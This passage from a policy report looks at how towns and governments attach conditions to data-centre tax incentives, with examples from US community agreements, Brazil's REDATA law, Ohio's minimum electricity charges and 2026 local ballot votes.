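The Federation of American Scientists describes penalties in the first three agreements in the table, which contradicts its conclusion that none of the agreements has binding job requirements. Even so, these requirements are modest. El Paso's tax incentives could reach $550m over all phases, or $11m for each of the 50 required jobs before any adjustment for the but-for share. Meta, which owns the campus, forecasts more than 300 employees there, but it could miss that forecast by 250 and still keep its full rebate.

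A large community fund can also hide a much larger tax break. Cedar Rapids will receive $18m for its fund over the life of the project and give an estimated $529m in tax rebates, or about $29 for every dollar paid into the fund. The city would still collect some tax from the site, so it may gain overall. St. Louis asked for almost $16m and offered no tax relief. It projects $432m in tax revenue over ten years.

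Selling the site can weaken an agreement. The federation found that many developers can transfer their rights to another company without the town's consent. Frederick County, Maryland, protects itself by making the obligations bind every later owner of the land.

Most of these agreements are too new to judge by results. The federation lists as an open research question whether any agreement has produced a new industry or a steady supply of trained workers. The people it interviewed knew of no data centre that had closed, so the closure clauses are also untested. In Marysville, a closure lasting more than a year would let the city recover up to three years of tax, with a claim on the property as security.

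### Training duties

Towns can ask a developer to pay for courses, take apprentices or hire a share of its workers locally. The Sabin Center's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) notes that agreements for other kinds of project already often cover local hiring, so towns have examples to copy. A model agreement from the NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation, reserves 40 to 50 per cent of jobs for local residents and adds funded apprenticeships, independent yearly audits and rising penalties for repeated breaches.

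The model is a campaign document, not a signed deal. A company could also meet a local-hiring share by employing guards and cleaners, so the share does not guarantee that anyone learns new skills. Frederick County's agreement includes money to build a training centre, which is a firmer commitment than a promise to support education, but the centre may not lead to graduates or jobs.

ITRI's contract with RCA, which set out how much training the engineers would get, is still a better model than any of these agreements. A similar clause for a data centre might require the operator to take 50 apprentices, teach half of them to maintain the cooling and power systems, and pay a fixed sum for each one who does not qualify. A college could check the result without access to the company's secrets.

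Governments might also fund training out of the subsidy itself. Bartik finds, according to the Upjohn Institute, that typical incentive packages bring only modest local benefits and that other services for businesses can do more. Packages that take money from schools can leave the local economy worse off.

### Local purchasing and trade rules

Governments use purchasing rules to try to create the kind of supplier links that helped Costa Rican firms grow. Malaysia's rules are the strictest of the earlier cases, with conditions of up to 40 per cent local content, while Britain only asks developers to prioritise British suppliers.

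World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid members from making a subsidy or tax break depend on buying domestic goods instead of imported ones. Brazil lost a case under these rules in 2018, after Japan and the European Union challenged tax breaks for locally made electronics and cars. Malaysia could face a similar complaint if its conditions cover equipment. However, the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019, so a government that loses a case can delay the outcome indefinitely by appealing.

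Governments have safer ways to help local firms. They can train suppliers, test their products, or introduce them to operators, as Costa Rica's matching programme does. They can also require a developer to publish its contracts early enough for local firms to bid. None of these measures forces a company to buy from local firms, so their success depends on those firms being good enough.

### Reserved computing and research in Brazil

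Brazil's REDATA scheme requires companies to reserve computing capacity and invest in the digital economy. It suspends federal taxes on data-centre equipment, including import duty, for five years, and cuts those taxes to zero once the company has met its obligations. *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, says the scheme covers both Brazilian and imported products. This should make it less open to a WTO complaint than Brazil's older tax breaks for electronics.

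In return, a company must:

- supply at least 10 per cent of the computing it installs under the scheme to the Brazilian market, to research institutions or to public bodies
- invest an amount equal to 2 per cent of the value of the equipment in Brazil, with at least 40 per cent of that going to digital projects in the North, Northeast and Centre-West
- use only renewable or low-emission electricity

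Instead of meeting the first duty, a company can invest a further 10 per cent of the equipment's value in research and development. In the three named regions, which are less developed than the south-east, the first two duties can fall by a fifth, to 8 and 1.6 per cent.

For the earlier example of a 100 MW site with $3.0bn of servers and network equipment, the duties would be:

- computing: 100 MW × 10% = 10 MW for Brazilian users
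- investment: $3.0bn × 2% = $60m, of which at least $24m would go to the three regions
- research in place of computing: $3.0bn × 10% = $300m

Most companies would probably choose to supply the computing. If they can sell it to Brazilian customers at their normal price, the requirement costs them very little, whereas the research option costs $300m. A cloud company with many Brazilian clients would meet the 10 per cent target without changing its plans. The requirement would matter more at a training campus rented to a single foreign developer, because the owner would have to keep some machines out of the lease.

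The $60m is a more dependable gain. It is more than eight times the yearly wages of the site's 100 operators, and it could pay for engineers and laboratories that outlast the servers. But the owner would owe the money only when buying equipment under the scheme, so payments would come in bursts.

REDATA began as a temporary decree in 2025, which lapsed because Congress did not vote on it. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed its replacement, Law 15,504, on 15 September 2026. Ribeiro's *Data center incentives become law, but disputes around them remain* (2026) reports that Congress also passed a companion measure to shield the tax breaks from federal spending limits. The government expected the tax breaks to cost R$5.2bn (about $1bn) in 2026 and R$1bn in each of the next two years, according to Senado Notícias' *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026).

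The law is in force, but the scheme needs detailed rules to work as intended. The law does not define which energy sources qualify, and companies and state governments have lobbied over the list. In early November, the minister Miriam Belchior said that the rules were nearly complete and that she expected them to be published in the week of 16 November. Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026) reported on 24 November that ministries were still arguing about natural gas and had not published the rules.

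The delay matters because Brazil starts to replace several of the suspended taxes in January 2027. *Antes de sanção, MDIC avisou que Redata teria efeitos limitados* (Ghirotto, Pupo and Fafá, 2026) reports that the industry ministry warned, before Lula signed the law, that this reform would limit the scheme's benefits. If the tax break shrinks, companies will have less reason to accept the duties that come with it. The scheme has no results to judge yet.

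### Ownership and joint ventures

A government can also take shares in a company, as Taiwan did with its first chip makers, or require a local partner. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in return for money it had already promised the company.

China requires foreign cloud companies to work through Chinese partners. Beijing Sinnet runs Amazon's cloud region in Beijing, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's service. The partners' engineers gain experience operating a large system, which Malaysian or Irish law does not guarantee to local firms. But Amazon and Microsoft still design the software, so the partners do not necessarily learn how to build a rival.

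China could impose this rule because companies wanted access to its customers. A region that offers only land and electricity would find it harder to do so, since an AI training site can serve customers anywhere. A small government shareholding may be more realistic. It would give the public part of the profit, but to secure skills the government would also need the right to place trainees or approve a sale.

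### Electricity charges for large users

Data centres can impose costs on other customers by reserving more power than they use. A utility may build a substation and power lines for 100 MW at a site that ends up drawing only 40 MW. *No Free Ride*, a paper from the centrist American think tank Third Way, recommends that large users pay for the capacity they reserve. It also proposes upfront payments for grid connections, minimum-use requirements, and penalties for abandoning a project.

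Suppose that a utility charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of grid capacity, and requires large users to pay for at least 85 per cent of what they reserve. For a site that reserves 100 MW but uses 40 MW:

- without a minimum: 40,000 kW × $10 × 12 = $4.8m a year
- with the minimum: 85,000 kW × $10 × 12 = $10.2m a year

The minimum charge shifts $5.4m a year in costs from other customers to the data centre. The price in this example is hypothetical, but Ohio adopted the 85 per cent rule in July 2025 for new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio. These data centres must pay the minimum charge for up to twelve years, including four years in which their demand can build up.

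Requests for connections there fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Much of the 17 GW that disappeared was probably speculative, because developers often apply in several places for one project. A shorter queue also helps other employers, because the utility can see how much capacity is really free.

These charges protect households and leave room on the grid for factories, but they do not train anyone or create suppliers, and they do little about prices in capacity auctions such as PJM's. Ireland goes further by requiring developers to provide their own generation or storage.

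### Competition, secrecy and the 2026 votes

Companies usually ask for tax breaks late in their search for a site. Justice and Shepherd explain that companies first rule out places with a high risk of natural disasters, poor infrastructure or expensive power, then ask those on the shortlist for incentives. By then each place has a serious chance of being chosen and a good reason to outbid the others.

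Apple used competition between states to its advantage in 2009. North Carolina seemed likely to win its data centre until the company showed more interest in Virginia. North Carolina's legislature then quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300m over three decades, and Apple chose the state. Virginia responded with a general exemption that now costs it well over $1bn a year. Between 37 and 42 American states have some data-centre incentive, and a third of states made theirs easier to get between 2012 and 2016.

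States could stop bidding against one another by agreeing on a common limit on subsidies, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. A national government is better placed to set the limit, much as the European Union restricts its members' subsidies through its state aid rules.

Secrecy further weakens towns' bargaining position. Tech Policy Press' *Community Benefits From a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order* cites an academic's finding that 25 of 31 Virginia communities with data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements. If a council can't name the company, it can't easily ask neighbouring councils what they obtained from it. In DeKalb, Illinois, the agreement lets the developer redact documents before the city releases them. The article calls for a ban on such secrecy and for 90 days' notice of each project, including the name of the company that will use it.

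Voters have begun to intervene. In 2026, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require public approval before the city offers a data centre any tax incentive. In June, 86 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that nearly all of them went against the industry. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

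These votes could help towns that still want a data centre get better terms, because developers have fewer alternatives. A town that bans data centres doesn't benefit in this way, because it has nothing to negotiate. Port Washington's rule gives officials more bargaining power than a ban would, because they can tell a developer that voters will reject a weak offer.

The threat of a referendum may also have made a developer more generous in Frederick County, though the evidence is thin. Residents there sought a vote to overturn the zoning for a large data-centre area, but Maryland's highest court blocked it. The county has since negotiated an agreement in which the developer would pay more than $110m for schools, parks, the training centre and other projects. However, the county also promised to freeze its zoning rules during construction, which is valuable to any builder and may also explain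 the payment.

### Whether conditions drive investors away

The usual objection to all these tools is that companies will go elsewhere. Some have paused projects, including OpenAI in Britain and Google in Finland. Data-centre companies in Brazil fear that long arguments over REDATA's rules will leave the scheme with little effect.

Stricter terms have not always driven developers away. Google announced new investment in Finland soon after the electricity tax it had objected to took effect, and Johor's data-centre sector kept growing while the state turned applicants away. In Ohio, developers still wanted 13 GW after the utility made them pay for the capacity they reserved. Georgia's evaluation suggests that most of its data centres would have come without any tax break, so many would probably also have accepted one with stricter conditions. These places all had something developers badly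 wanted, such as spare power or a position near a large market, and a remote county without those advantages can ask less of developers.

If training 50 apprentices costs $50,000 each a year for four years, the total is $10m, or about 0.2 per cent of the $4.4bn investment in a 100 MW site. Delay costs the owner of such a site an estimated $10.4m a week, according to the Carnegie study. An owner would therefore gain from agreeing to train the apprentices if the government could connect the site two weeks sooner in return.

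For the same reason, a condition with no direct cost can be expensive if it causes delay. A 90-day notice period would cost the owner about $134m if it delayed the opening by 90 days. The notice period need not delay the opening, because the utility can study the grid connection during the same three months.

Companies also value certainty. Industry representatives told Justice and Shepherd that an exemption's end date is one of the features that matter most to them. But the Federation of American Scientists advises governments not to grant tax breaks for more than five years without a chance to renegotiate, because nobody knows what the sites will be worth or how many people they will need. A contract could meet both concerns by setting in advance a review date and a formula for adjusting the tax break, for instance reducing it if the number of employees falls.

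One local official told the federation that before a developer arrives, a town should decide whether it wants data centres, where, and on what terms. A town that has published its terms can approve a suitable project quickly and has less reason to improvise when a company mentions a rival site.
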